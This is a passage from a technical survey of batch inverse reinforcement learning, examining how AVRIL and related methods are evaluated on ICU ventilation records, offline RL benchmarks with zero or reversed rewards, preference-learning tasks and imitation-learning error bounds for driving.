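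$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R(s,a))\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the clinician's action. Chan and van der Schaar note that this term alone is standard behaviour cloning, with the Q-values as logits (the raw scores a classifier converts into probabilities).

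The KL term keeps the reward close to the prior $p$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The last term connects the two networks. The expression $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$ is the implied reward, which is the reward for the patient's step if the Q-values are correct. The term acts as a penalty when the reward network assigns a low probability to the implied reward, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

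The trained policy picks the action with the highest $Q_\theta$. Since $\phi$ does not appear in the first term, the reward can affect this policy only through the penalty.

### A weak penalty leaves the reward near its prior

If $\lambda$ is zero, the objective splits into two unrelated problems. The Q-network becomes an ordinary clone, and the reward network reproduces the prior, with a mean of zero for every patient and treatment. The action-matching score is then the clone's score, even though the reward network has learned nothing from the data.

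A small positive $\lambda$ gives nearly the same result. Hold the Q-network fixed and let $r$ be the implied reward for one logged step. Setting the derivative of the last two terms with respect to $\mu$ to zero gives

$$-\mu + \frac{\lambda (r-\mu)}{\sigma^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}\, r$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, the best variance is close to 1 and the reward's mean is only 0.09. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the objective for this single step keeps growing as the variance shrinks towards zero around $r$, so the reward network's distribution concentrates on whatever value the Q-network implies.

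Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found both extremes in practice. They tested a version of AVRIL that knew the dynamics on a grid of nine squares, with a goal worth 100 and an obstacle worth −30. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the posterior was essentially the prior. At 0.5, its standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares. At 0.2, which they used for their main comparison, the rewards were still centred near zero in almost every square. AVRIL's value estimates were also close to zero, yet its action predictions were consistent with the demonstrations.

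Bajgar and colleagues point out that the original study gives no guidance on choosing $\lambda$. Action matching would be a poor way to choose it, because a setting that leaves the reward at its prior can match actions as well as behavioural cloning does.

### Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state

A stronger penalty does not settle which reward is right. Add a number $c(s)$ to the Q-value of every action in state $s$. Each exponential in the first term is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{\beta c(s)}$, which cancels, so the action probabilities do not change. The implied reward, however, changes by

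$$c(s) - \gamma\, c(s')$$

This is potential-based shaping with potential $-c$.

Suppose clinicians ventilate a patient on two successive days, and then the record ends. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. On day 1 the Q-values are 3 for ventilating and 1 for not ventilating, and on day 2 they are 2 and 0. The implied reward for ventilating on day 1 is $3 - 0.9 \times 2 = 1.2$. On day 2 it is 2, because there is no later value to subtract.

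| Constant added on day 1 | Constant added on day 2 | Probability of ventilating, each day | Implied reward, day 1 | Implied reward, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 88% | −3.3 | 7 |
| −3 | −2 | 88% | 0 | 0 |

All three rows have the same likelihood and the same action matching. If no state occurs twice in the log, we can choose the constants to give the logged steps any implied rewards, starting with the last step and working backwards.

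The KL term does narrow the choice. Chan and van der Schaar show that if the reward's mean equals the implied reward, the KL term includes a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)^2$$

for each logged step. Over the two days, this comes to 2.7 for the first row, 29.9 for the second and 0 for the third. The objective therefore favours the third row, in which every logged step has a reward of zero. They describe the KL term as a way to stop the reward from overfitting to the policy. It does produce a definite answer, but the answer is the reward nearest to a prior that the researchers chose for simplicity, and nothing in the log indicates that the clinicians' own reward is close to zero.

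Shaping would be harmless here if the reward network also learned rewards for treatments that clinicians did not give. In the third row, the Q-value of not ventilating on day 2 is −2, and a reward of −2 for that choice would still lead a planner to ventilate. But AVRIL compares the two networks only at logged steps. Unless similar patients went without ventilation, the reward for not ventilating also stays near zero, and the reward gives a planner no basis for choosing between them.

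Real logs limit this problem. If clinicians ventilated some patients and not others in nearly the same state, the Q-values of the two choices must reflect how often clinicians made each one, so both implied rewards can be zero only if the patients' later values differ. Another constraint is to make the reward depend on the state alone, which Chan and van der Schaar recommend for separating the expert's goals from the dynamics. Treatments can then differ in value only through their consequences. Under either constraint, the prior still determines the choice among the remaining rewards.

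### Ventilation and antibiotics in intensive care

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III, with one decision per patient per day. In one task, the choice was whether to ventilate the patient. The other task added the choice of whether to give antibiotics, which made four possible actions.

Chan and van der Schaar compared AVRIL with behaviour cloning and four other methods. DSFN is Lee and colleagues' batch IRL method, and EDM is Jarrett and colleagues' distribution-matching method. ValueDICE is an adversarial imitation method adapted to fixed data. RCAL is a form of cloning that penalises large implied rewards without training a reward network. Chan and van der Schaar used the same network architecture for all methods, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and tuned the learning rates separately. They also ran a check on AVRIL's reward, labelled A-RL.

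| Method | Ventilation | Ventilation and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 87.3 ± 0.7% | 70.0 ± 0.9% |
| ValueDICE | 87.9 ± 0.2% | 71.0 ± 0.5% |
| RCAL | 87.0 ± 1.2% | 70.2 ± 0.8% |
| DSFN | 86.9 ± 0.5% | 68.3 ± 0.7% |
| EDM | 88.2 ± 1.1% | 71.6 ± 0.8% |
| A-RL | 87.5 ± 1.0% | 71.8 ± 1.0% |
| AVRIL | 89.1 ± 0.2% | 75.4 ± 0.1% |

For ventilation, all the scores lie within 2.2 percentage points, and AVRIL is 1.8 points ahead of plain cloning. With four actions, its lead is 5.4 points. The clone had the same architecture, so the extra terms in AVRIL's objective probably help it predict treatment. RCAL also shrinks the implied reward but scored only 0.2 points above cloning, so shrinkage alone does not explain AVRIL's gain.

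Better prediction is still not evidence that the reward is correct. The KL term and the penalty restrict the Q-network, which often helps a network trained on limited data predict new cases. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, can have the same effect without any reward. The 75.4% is the Q-network's score, and replacing the reward network with random numbers after training would not change that score.

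### A-RL: a new Q-network trained on the learned reward

Chan and van der Schaar tested the reward separately. For A-RL, they trained a new Q-network offline, treating AVRIL's learned reward as the true one. The new policy matched 87.5% of ventilation decisions and 71.8% of the four-way decisions, 1.6 and 3.6 points below AVRIL.

This is a better test than AVRIL's own score because the reward now helps produce the policy. The cloning likelihood is no longer in the objective, so a reward network filled with random numbers could change the result. The drop of 3.6 points may come from the reward or from the difficulty of learning Q-values offline. Chan and van der Schaar favour the second explanation. They note that off-policy learning from a learned reward tends to suffer, which was one reason they trained the policy jointly.

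A-RL also did about as well as the clone. It was 1.8 points ahead with four actions, but the two tied on AUC (0.864) and on average precision (0.665), which measures how reliably a model's higher probabilities pick out the treatments clinicians gave. For ventilation, A-RL had a lower AUC than the clone (0.904 against 0.916) but a higher average precision.

The new Q-network learned from the same log, in which clinicians chose every action. As the sepsis study illustrated, a Q-network trained only on an expert's log can rank the logged actions highest even when the reward is constant. Chan and van der Schaar did not repeat A-RL with a constant or random reward, so it is unclear how much of the 71.8% depends on the reward AVRIL learned. They scored A-RL on held-out patients, whose states also resulted from clinicians' decisions. If the reward wrongly favoured leaving a patient on a ventilator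 after a complication that clinicians usually prevent, the score would hardly change, because the held-out records would contain few such patients.

Chan and van der Schaar conclude that the learned reward "can be used to relearn in the environment very effectively". A-RL supports a narrower claim, because the new network never acted in an environment. They had simulators for three control tasks and could have trained a new policy on the reward and run it there, but they reported no A-RL results for those tasks.

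The AVRIL paper also examined the reward directly. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average. In a linear version of the reward based only on the patient's state, blood pressure had the largest weight. Both patterns are medically plausible but, as with the sepsis reward, the first pattern could equally come from a behavioral clone.

### High uncertainty where the expert never went

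A posterior is useful partly because it can show where the data provide little information about the reward. Chan and van der Schaar illustrated this on a grid of 100 squares with a true reward of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. The reward's standard deviation was high in squares that the expert rarely visited and low along the expert's usual routes.

The average reward was highest in the correct corner. With that corner scaled to 1.0, a square two steps away reached 0.8, although its true reward is zero. The uncertainty at that square was also high, which was a reason to distrust the estimate.

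The same warning would help with hospital records, but a planner that uses only the average reward doesn't receive it and treats an unfamiliar state as ordinary. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case on a nine-square grid with an obstacle worth −30, which the expert always avoided. Because the obstacle never appeared in the 50 logged steps, AVRIL estimated its reward to be no lower than that of most other squares. The expert's detour was evidence that the obstacle was bad, but AVRIL could not use it without knowing where the other moves would have led. A version given the true dynamics corrected the error.

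AVRIL's low uncertainty along familiar routes is harder to interpret, because it reflects the use of a single Q-network as well as the amount of data. In the ventilation example, many rewards fit the logged steps equally well, so a full posterior should stay wide even for common patients. AVRIL keeps only one set of Q-values and ties the reward to it. In the same 2024 study, Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with ValueWalk, a slower method that samples many sets of Q-values and calculates the reward for each. AVRIL's posteriors were much narrower than ValueWalk's for some squares, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle.

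### Live returns and confidence on the control tasks

Chan and van der Schaar tested policies on Cartpole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), running each learned policy for 300 live episodes. They varied the number of expert trajectories, up to 15. AVRIL reached the expert's level in all three tasks, though it sometimes needed more trajectories than the specialised imitation methods.

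As in the sepsis study's simulated tasks, live returns are good evidence about the policy, but the policy here is still the Q-network. Behaviour cloning and EDM competed in the same tests without producing a separate reward, so a near-expert return is not evidence about AVRIL's reward network.

Later comparisons sometimes mix tests of the learned reward with tests of the policy. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured how much less true reward AVRIL's behaviour earned than optimal behaviour. In a gridworld, that behaviour came from new agents, each trained on a reward drawn from AVRIL's posterior. In a sepsis simulator with continuous states, it came from the AVRIL agent itself. The gridworld result therefore tests the reward and the sepsis result tests the Q-network, although both have the same name.

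In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues assessed the confidence of predictions on the same three control tasks, using 100 held-out trajectories. They measured log-likelihood and predictive entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several actions. As the number of training trajectories rose from 1 to 15, ValueWalk's log-likelihood improved and its entropy fell, as expected when a model gains information. AVRIL's entropy tended to rise. Its log-likelihood improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, where it began at about −10 per action, equivalent to assigning the expert's choice a probability of about 0.00005 among only four options.

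A model that starts out overconfident should become less certain as it sees more cases, so rising entropy isn't necessarily a fault. The low starting likelihood suggests that this happened here, and Bajgar and colleagues interpret the pattern as possible overfitting when data are scarce. Action matching would miss much of this because it ignores confidence. However, ValueWalk's test policy also chose actions from Q-values, so these results compare two policies rather than two rewards.

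Even log-likelihood can rank policies wrongly. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared AVRIL with behaviour cloning on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. AVRIL had the better average log-likelihood on held-out expert actions, −8.79 against −14.81, but in play it scored −5.2 and the clone scored 19.1. AVRIL's results varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 9.7, but the difference in play is large.

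### Training a new policy with access to the environment

In the 2026 study, Bajgar and colleagues also ran the test that A-RL left out. They generated 100 random grids of 64 squares and gave each method five expert trajectories of at most five steps. They then used the true dynamics to compute the best policy for each method's average reward, and measured how much true reward that policy earned, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

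| Method | Distance of action predictions from reference | True rewards inside 90% interval | Return of re-optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (reference) | 0 | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.207 | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 0.250 | 52.1% | −22.2 |

The study introduces QVIRL, which resembles AVRIL but keeps a distribution over Q-values instead of a single estimate. The first column of figures gives the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical action probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. By that measure, AVRIL's predictions were only slightly further from the reference than QVIRL's. But a policy re-optimised on AVRIL's reward did worse than choosing actions at random, while one re-optimised on QVIRL's reward came close to the reference.

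AVRIL had some help in this comparison, which used the version that knows the dynamics and the $\lambda$ that worked best on 10 separate grids. But the test was also hard, because the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 squares, which gave the prior a large influence. AVRIL might do better with more data. A more cautious policy, chosen to do well under the worst 10% of AVRIL's plausible rewards, scored 36.7, so the uncertainty estimates contained some useful information that the average reward lacked.

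*BiCQL-ML*, a batch method from November 2025, also has a cloning term in its reward learning, but its evaluation does train a new policy. The method alternates between learning Q-values for the current reward and updating the reward to fit those Q-values. To discourage high values for actions missing from the log, it adds a penalty with weight $\alpha$ to the Q-learning loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)} - Q(s,a_E)\Big) = -\alpha \log \pi(a_E \mid s)$$

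Here $a_E$ is the logged action and $\pi$ is the policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$. The right-hand side is the behaviour-cloning loss.

In this method, the penalty is also what makes the reward change. Let $V(s')$ be the soft value of the next state, and suppose each state and action has its own Q-value. Minimising the Q-learning loss for a logged action gives

$$Q(s,a_E) = R(s,a_E) + \gamma V(s') + \alpha\big(1 - \pi(a_E \mid s)\big)$$

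The reward update then fits $R$ to $Q(s,a_E) - \gamma V(s')$, which is the old reward plus $\alpha(1 - \pi(a_E \mid s))$. An expert action therefore gains reward as long as the Q-values give it a probability below 1. Without the penalty, the reward would stay at its random starting values.

A high action-matching score would therefore be weak evidence for this reward too. *BiCQL-ML* instead freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it using a standard algorithm with access to the simulator, and measures that policy's true return. It does this for four simulated walking and running robots, with either 1 or 10 expert trajectories. With one trajectory, the new policies beat behaviour cloning and two adversarial imitation methods on three of the four robots, while ValueDICE was slightly ahead on Half-Cheetah.

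Since the new policy explores for itself, this test can expose a reward that is high in states the expert never visited. However, the test leaves the dynamics unchanged, and on some robots even a crude reward can help. The standard Hopper, Walker and Ant tasks, unlike Half-Cheetah, end when the robot falls, so any constant positive reward encourages it to stay upright. The updates in *BiCQL-ML* raise the rewards of expert actions, which could create a similar incentive. Training a policy on a constant reward would show how much of the return comes from staying upright alone.

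## Offline reinforcement learning with zero, random and reversed rewards

A stricter version of the action-matching test discards the cloned policy, trains a new one offline on the learned reward, and checks whether it chooses the expert's actions. Chan and van der Schaar did this for AVRIL in their A-RL check. The new policy has no explicit cloning term, but its agreement with the expert need not come from the reward. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed log, and it relies on algorithms that avoid actions missing from that log. If the log records only an expert, the policy can therefore match the expert even when the reward is zero, random or reversed.

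### How offline algorithms avoid unlogged actions

As in the sepsis study, a Q-network trained on a fixed log can only guess the values of actions that the log lacks. Ordinary Q-learning makes this worse because each update uses the maximum Q-value over the next actions, which tends to select the most inflated guess. Offline algorithms therefore build in some form of caution:

- Value penalties lower the Q-values of unlogged actions relative to logged ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses the penalty that *BiCQL-ML* adopted, which is a multiple of the behaviour-cloning loss.
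- Policy constraints keep the policy close to the one that produced the log. In the method of Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, a model trained on the log proposes actions and the Q-network picks among them.
- In-sample updates use the values of logged actions only. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces the maximum with an estimate of how well the better logged actions turn out. It then trains a policy to copy logged actions, with more weight on those that have higher values.

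The last step of IQL is called advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which is also an algorithm in its own right. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{log}}\Big[\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\eta\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state and $\eta$ sets how strongly the values affect the weights. If the reward is zero everywhere, every weight is 1. The objective is then exactly that of behaviour cloning, as Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, point out.

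Other rewards change the weights, but the weights are always positive. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that action has all the weight there, whatever the reward. If the log contains several actions for the state, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\eta\big)$$

where $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the action's share of the log. This is the formula for a KL penalty towards a clone, with the log's own frequencies in place of the clone's. Suppose clinicians treat 90% of patients in some state. With $\eta = 1/3$, waiting becomes the top choice only if its Q-value is higher by more than 0.73. With $\eta = 10/3$, the difference must exceed 7.3.

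### One logged action and a penalty on the other

Suppose a log contains a single state, low blood pressure, which recurs every hour, and clinicians always respond with a vasopressor. No logged step involves waiting, so the Q-network's estimate for waiting stays at its starting value of 0, from which the algorithm subtracts a penalty $p$. If each treatment earns a reward of $r$ and the discount factor is 0.9, treating every hour is worth $r/(1-0.9) = 10r$, so the policy treats whenever $10r > -p$.

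| Reward per treated hour | Value of always treating | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 0 | 0 | Tie | Treat | Treat |
| −0.1 | −1 | Wait | Treat | Treat |
| −1 | −10 | Wait | Wait | Treat |

With a reward of zero, any penalty produces the clinicians' action. A penalty can also override a reversed reward, and even a small one is enough if the reversal is mild, but stronger reversals need larger penalties.

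The table has no column for the reward of waiting because training never uses it. Before training, researchers label each logged step with the learned reward, and none of those steps involves waiting, so the policy would still treat even if the learned reward for waiting were 1,000.

The same thing happens with the wrong reward in the lane example, which gives 0.95 for staying off the lane. That reward differs from the true one only for drifting and for staying off, and the expert does neither. Both rewards therefore give the expert's log the same labels, and no algorithm that uses only the labelled log can distinguish them. If the log includes some slips, a cautious algorithm returns the expert's policy and matches 100% of actions. Exact planning with the wrong reward matched only 95.2%, so the error lowers the match rate under exact planning but would not lower it after offline retraining.

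### Reversed rewards on robot benchmarks

The main early demonstration comes from Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the true rewards in standard logs of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained policies with five offline algorithms, in about 16,000 training runs, and measured the true reward each policy earned in the simulator.

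Fifteen of the logs come from D4RL, a widely used benchmark, and cover three robots (Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah) learning to move forward. Each robot has logs from random, half-trained and expert policies, and from mixtures of these. The table gives selected results, scaled so that a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Li and colleagues could prove mathematically that the ATAC algorithm is cautious.

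| Log | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, expert | IQL | 96.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | CQL | 92.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 |
| Walker, expert | ATAC | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 | 108.3 |
| Hopper, expert | IQL | 110.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 110.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
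| Half-Cheetah, half-trained and expert | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

In Half-Cheetah, the reversed reward increases with the robot's backward speed, yet policies trained with it on the expert logs run forwards at close to expert speed. IQL with zero reward scores the same as behaviour cloning, as expected from the algebra above.

The apparent exception, IQL on Hopper's expert log, comes from comparing logs that differ in more than their rewards. In the Hopper and Walker logs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the steps in which the robot falls. When they deleted those steps and kept the true reward, IQL scored only 24.3, so the deletion explains the drop better than the wrong rewards do. The deletion also produced a case in which random rewards beat the true reward, so a low score after offline retraining does not prove that the reward is bad either.

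Two choices in the study probably helped the policies trained on wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of caution separately for each reward, using the true returns of trial policies in the simulator. For ATAC, they chose the most cautious setting on 11 of the 15 logs with the reversed reward, compared with 4 with the true reward. ATAC also began with 100,000 steps of behaviour cloning. A hospital has no true returns to tune on, but tuning for action matching on validation patients would also favour caution.

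The random reward was also a mild test, because Li and colleagues drew a new number for every logged step, and over many similar steps these numbers average out to a constant. A fixed random function of the state and action would be a harder test, because it would consistently favour some behaviours, as a wrong learned reward does.

### How a wrong reward can beat the clone

On the half-trained Hopper log, ATAC scored above 90 with all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning scored 53.3. Caution can therefore do more than copy. Li and colleagues explain this by what they call a survival instinct, an incentive to remain within the log over the long run. They show that a sufficiently cautious algorithm approximately solves

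$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ never reaching a state and action outside the log}$$

where $\tilde R$ is the wrong reward. In their proof, a cautious algorithm is one whose policy does well under every reward that agrees with the labels on the log, including rewards that are very low everywhere else. A policy that often left the log would do badly under some of those rewards. With the falls deleted, a Hopper policy can remain within the log only by staying upright, and in this log the robots that stayed up longest also travelled furthest.

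The theory guarantees low regret from a wrong reward if the log covers everything the best policy does, the algorithm is cautious enough, and the log has a "positive data bias". The last condition means that every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem earns close to the highest possible true reward. A log from an optimal expert has this property for any reward, because a policy can stay within the log only by following the expert.

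Clinicians fit this last case only roughly. Li and colleagues note that the property can fail if an expert occasionally takes very bad actions, since those actions are then in the log and a wrong reward may favour them. In the theory, an action is either in the log or not, but many practical algorithms also penalise rare actions more than common ones, as in the example where clinicians treat 90% of patients. A reward may therefore need to be very wrong before it changes the top choice.

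The effect also appeared in robot-arm tasks from a second benchmark, Meta-World, where most of the logged behaviour came from a scripted policy with added noise. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the reversed reward, while behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time. Li and colleagues ended an episode as a success when the robot reached its goal and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps. A cautious algorithm assigns a low value to the unknown future after a cut-off, so it favours successful episodes even if the reward does not.

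Studies of batch IRL often use a behavior-cloned policy as their baseline, but these results show that this is not enough. A policy trained on a learned reward could beat that baseline by a wide margin because of the algorithm's pessimism and the way the log was recorded, even if the reward contributed nothing.

### Logs that separate good rewards from bad ones

The reward matters more when a policy can behave in several different ways and still stay within the logged data. The mixed Half-Cheetah log contains both slow and fast running, and the robot cannot fall in a way that ends the episode. ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41.0 and 46.4 with the wrong ones. Scores also tended to differ between rewards on logs collected from many different policies during training.

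Even with varied data, the algorithm affects whether the test is useful. On the same mixed log, CQL scored 75.2 with the true reward and 81.2 with zero reward, but only 42.4 with the reversed reward. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from a requested total reward instead of maximising reward, scored between 78.3 and 81.1 with all four rewards. An analyst using it would learn almost nothing about a reward from the policy's performance, even on this log.

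Shin and colleagues had already looked for logs on which the reward matters. They learn rewards from a person's preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours, and they wanted benchmarks on which good performance would be evidence of a good reward. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), describes the same aim of finding tasks where a zero or constant reward does badly.

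For each task, they trained policies on the true reward, on zero, and on a constant equal to the log's average reward. They also included a policy that acts at random. Their main measure compares the true-reward policy with the best of these alternatives:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{average}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random policy}}),\,0\big)}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{average}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random policy}})}$$

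On a medium-sized maze, AWR earned 134.6 with the true reward, 34.5 with zero reward and 30.5 with a constant reward, while a random policy earned 44.8. The degradation was 86.3%, well above the 20% threshold for classifying a task as one on which the reward matters. In the logged data, the ball travels to many different goals, so staying close to the logged behavior doesn't determine where the ball should go.

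Trained on Half-Cheetah's expert log, AWR scored 467.8 with the true reward and 493.1 with zero reward, which counts as zero degradation. This is weak evidence that the reward is unnecessary, because both policies were poor. BEAR, another offline algorithm, provides more convincing evidence. On the same log, it scored 11,329 with the true reward and 10,628 with zero reward, so the policy trained with zero reward also performed well.

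On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the true-reward policy scores 100, one version of their method scored 103.0 on the half-trained Half-Cheetah log and 86.4 in the medium maze. The constant reward scored 97.5 on the Half-Cheetah log, and the better of the two dummy rewards scored −11.5 in the maze. The learned reward therefore added only 5.5 points over the control on Half-Cheetah, where its score was higher, and about 98 points in the maze.

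A constant reward is not a neutral control when episodes can end early. Shin and colleagues explain that AWR then gives more weight to longer episodes if the constant is positive and to shorter ones if it is negative. A reward of zero avoids this for AWR.

### Learned rewards between true and zero

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use the same kind of control. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty about a reward network by updating a small set of numbers that determine its weights, and uses that uncertainty to choose which comparison to request next. They tested it on 12 D4RL tasks with simulated annotators.

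They state in the appendix that offline algorithms trained only on logs of expert behaviour will "largely ignore reward information" and act much like behaviour cloning. For each task they therefore trained one reference policy on the true reward and another on zero reward, and compared both with the policies trained on learned rewards. They trained all the policies with IQL, using five training runs of a million updates and five test episodes every 50,000 updates. On most tasks, the policies trained on learned rewards performed no better than the true-reward policy and no worse than the zero-reward policy.

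The appendix also reports each method's average log-likelihood on held-out preferences when it used five reward models. Assigning each option a probability of 0.5 would give −0.693.

| Method | Log-likelihood of held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | −0.220 |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | −0.518 |
| Dropout (one network with parts randomly switched off) | −0.774 |

Dropout did worse than random guessing in this test, and it still scored only −0.721 with the 100 sampled models used in the main experiments. Yet policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well across the 12 tasks. Zhou and Biyik note that earlier work had also found no consistent link between how well a reward model predicts preferences and how well a policy trained on it performs.

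The tie has at least two possible explanations, which the reference policies can help separate. If the true-reward and zero-reward policies perform alike on a task, almost any reward will lead to a similar policy, so the tie reveals little about the reward models. If the two policies score far apart, a tie near the higher score suggests that even the less accurate models ranked the important behaviours correctly. An average over all 12 tasks mixes these cases, so comparing the models on each task is more informative.

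### Credit for what a reward adds

The same control applies when the score is action matching. A learned reward earns credit only for what it adds over a dummy reward in the same pipeline:

$$\text{credit}(\hat R) = S(\hat R) - \max_{R_0} S(R_0)$$

Here $S$ is the score of a policy trained offline on the given reward, and $R_0$ is the zero, random or reversed reward. In the A-RL check, the policy trained on AVRIL's reward matched 71.8% of the four-way decisions. If a policy trained on a zero reward matched 70%, the credit due to AVRIL's reward would be at most 1.8 points.

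Only the reward should change, as in the control suggested for the sepsis study. The algorithm should be tuned as thoroughly for each dummy reward as for the learned one, because more caution can give a bad reward a good score. A random reward should also vary about as much as the learned one, because the scale of the reward affects whether a penalty overrides it. In the blood-pressure example, a penalty of 2 overrode a reward of −0.1 but not one of −1.

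A learned reward may earn zero credit because it contains no useful information, or because the log and the algorithm produce similar results with any reward. In a simulator, researchers could distinguish these cases by training on a reward known to be correct, but hospitals have no such reward. With hospital data, researchers could instead retrain on a more varied log, for example by learning the reward from senior clinicians' decisions and adding less experienced clinicians' records for the retraining. Retraining in a live simulator makes this caution unnecessary.

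Positive credit shows that the reward contains information about the expert's behaviour, but not necessarily about the expert's goals. In *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning*, Smith, Maystre and colleagues (2023) combine a small expert log with a larger exploratory one, and assign a reward of 1 to every state-action pair in the expert log and 0 to everything else. On continuous control tasks, offline training on a relaxed version of this reward imitated experts about as well as leading methods did, with too few demonstrations for behaviour cloning to succeed. Such a reward could earn much credit against a zero reward on a varied log, although it only records what the expert did.

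## Driving: prediction error on recorded states against driving performance

Driving researchers can score a model against a log of expert driving and then let it drive in a simulator. They call the first test open-loop and the second closed-loop, because in the second the model's actions affect its later inputs. Hospital data allow only the open-loop test. The driving studies test whether a policy that is accurate on expert states also drives well in the states its own actions lead to. They score policies, not rewards, so they can't show whether a learned reward is correct.

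### How a 1% error rate becomes 37 mistakes

Suppose a policy drives for 100 steps and errs on 1% of expert states. Its action matching is 99%, which suggests about one mistake per drive. But suppose its first error takes it somewhere it never learned to handle, so that every later action is wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this case to explain why errors compound. With an error rate of $\epsilon$, the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the policy is then wrong for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of mistakes is

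$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T - \frac{(1-\epsilon)\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big]}{\epsilon}$$

If a policy has probability $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step after that wrong, it makes 37.2 mistakes on average for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, it averages 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

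Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the quadratic bound mentioned earlier for a hospital stay. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost. Then

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$$

The reasoning is short if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Until its first error, the policy visits the same states as the expert. Let $\epsilon_t$ be its error rate on the expert's states at step $t$. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, and that error can add at most $T$ to the total cost. The expected added cost is therefore at most $T(\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_T)$, which equals $T^2\epsilon$ because $\epsilon$ is the average of the $\epsilon_t$.

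In the example, the bound is 100 mistakes in 100 steps. A policy can reach it by always choosing the wrong action at the first step and the right one in every other expert state. Its action matching is 99%, but if the first choice determines the whole route, the policy makes a mistake at all 100 steps.

A better algorithm can't remove the quadratic growth in $T$ in general. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any method given $N$ expert trajectories, there is a problem with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states in which the method's expected loss is at least of order $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$. This holds even if the method can query the expert while it learns. When the transition probabilities are known and the expert is deterministic, their algorithm reduces the growth to $T^{3/2}$.

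### When a policy can recover

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives conditions under which a policy's extra cost relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the drive, $T$. Suppose the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches when it drives, and a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The policy's extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. The value of $u$ is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

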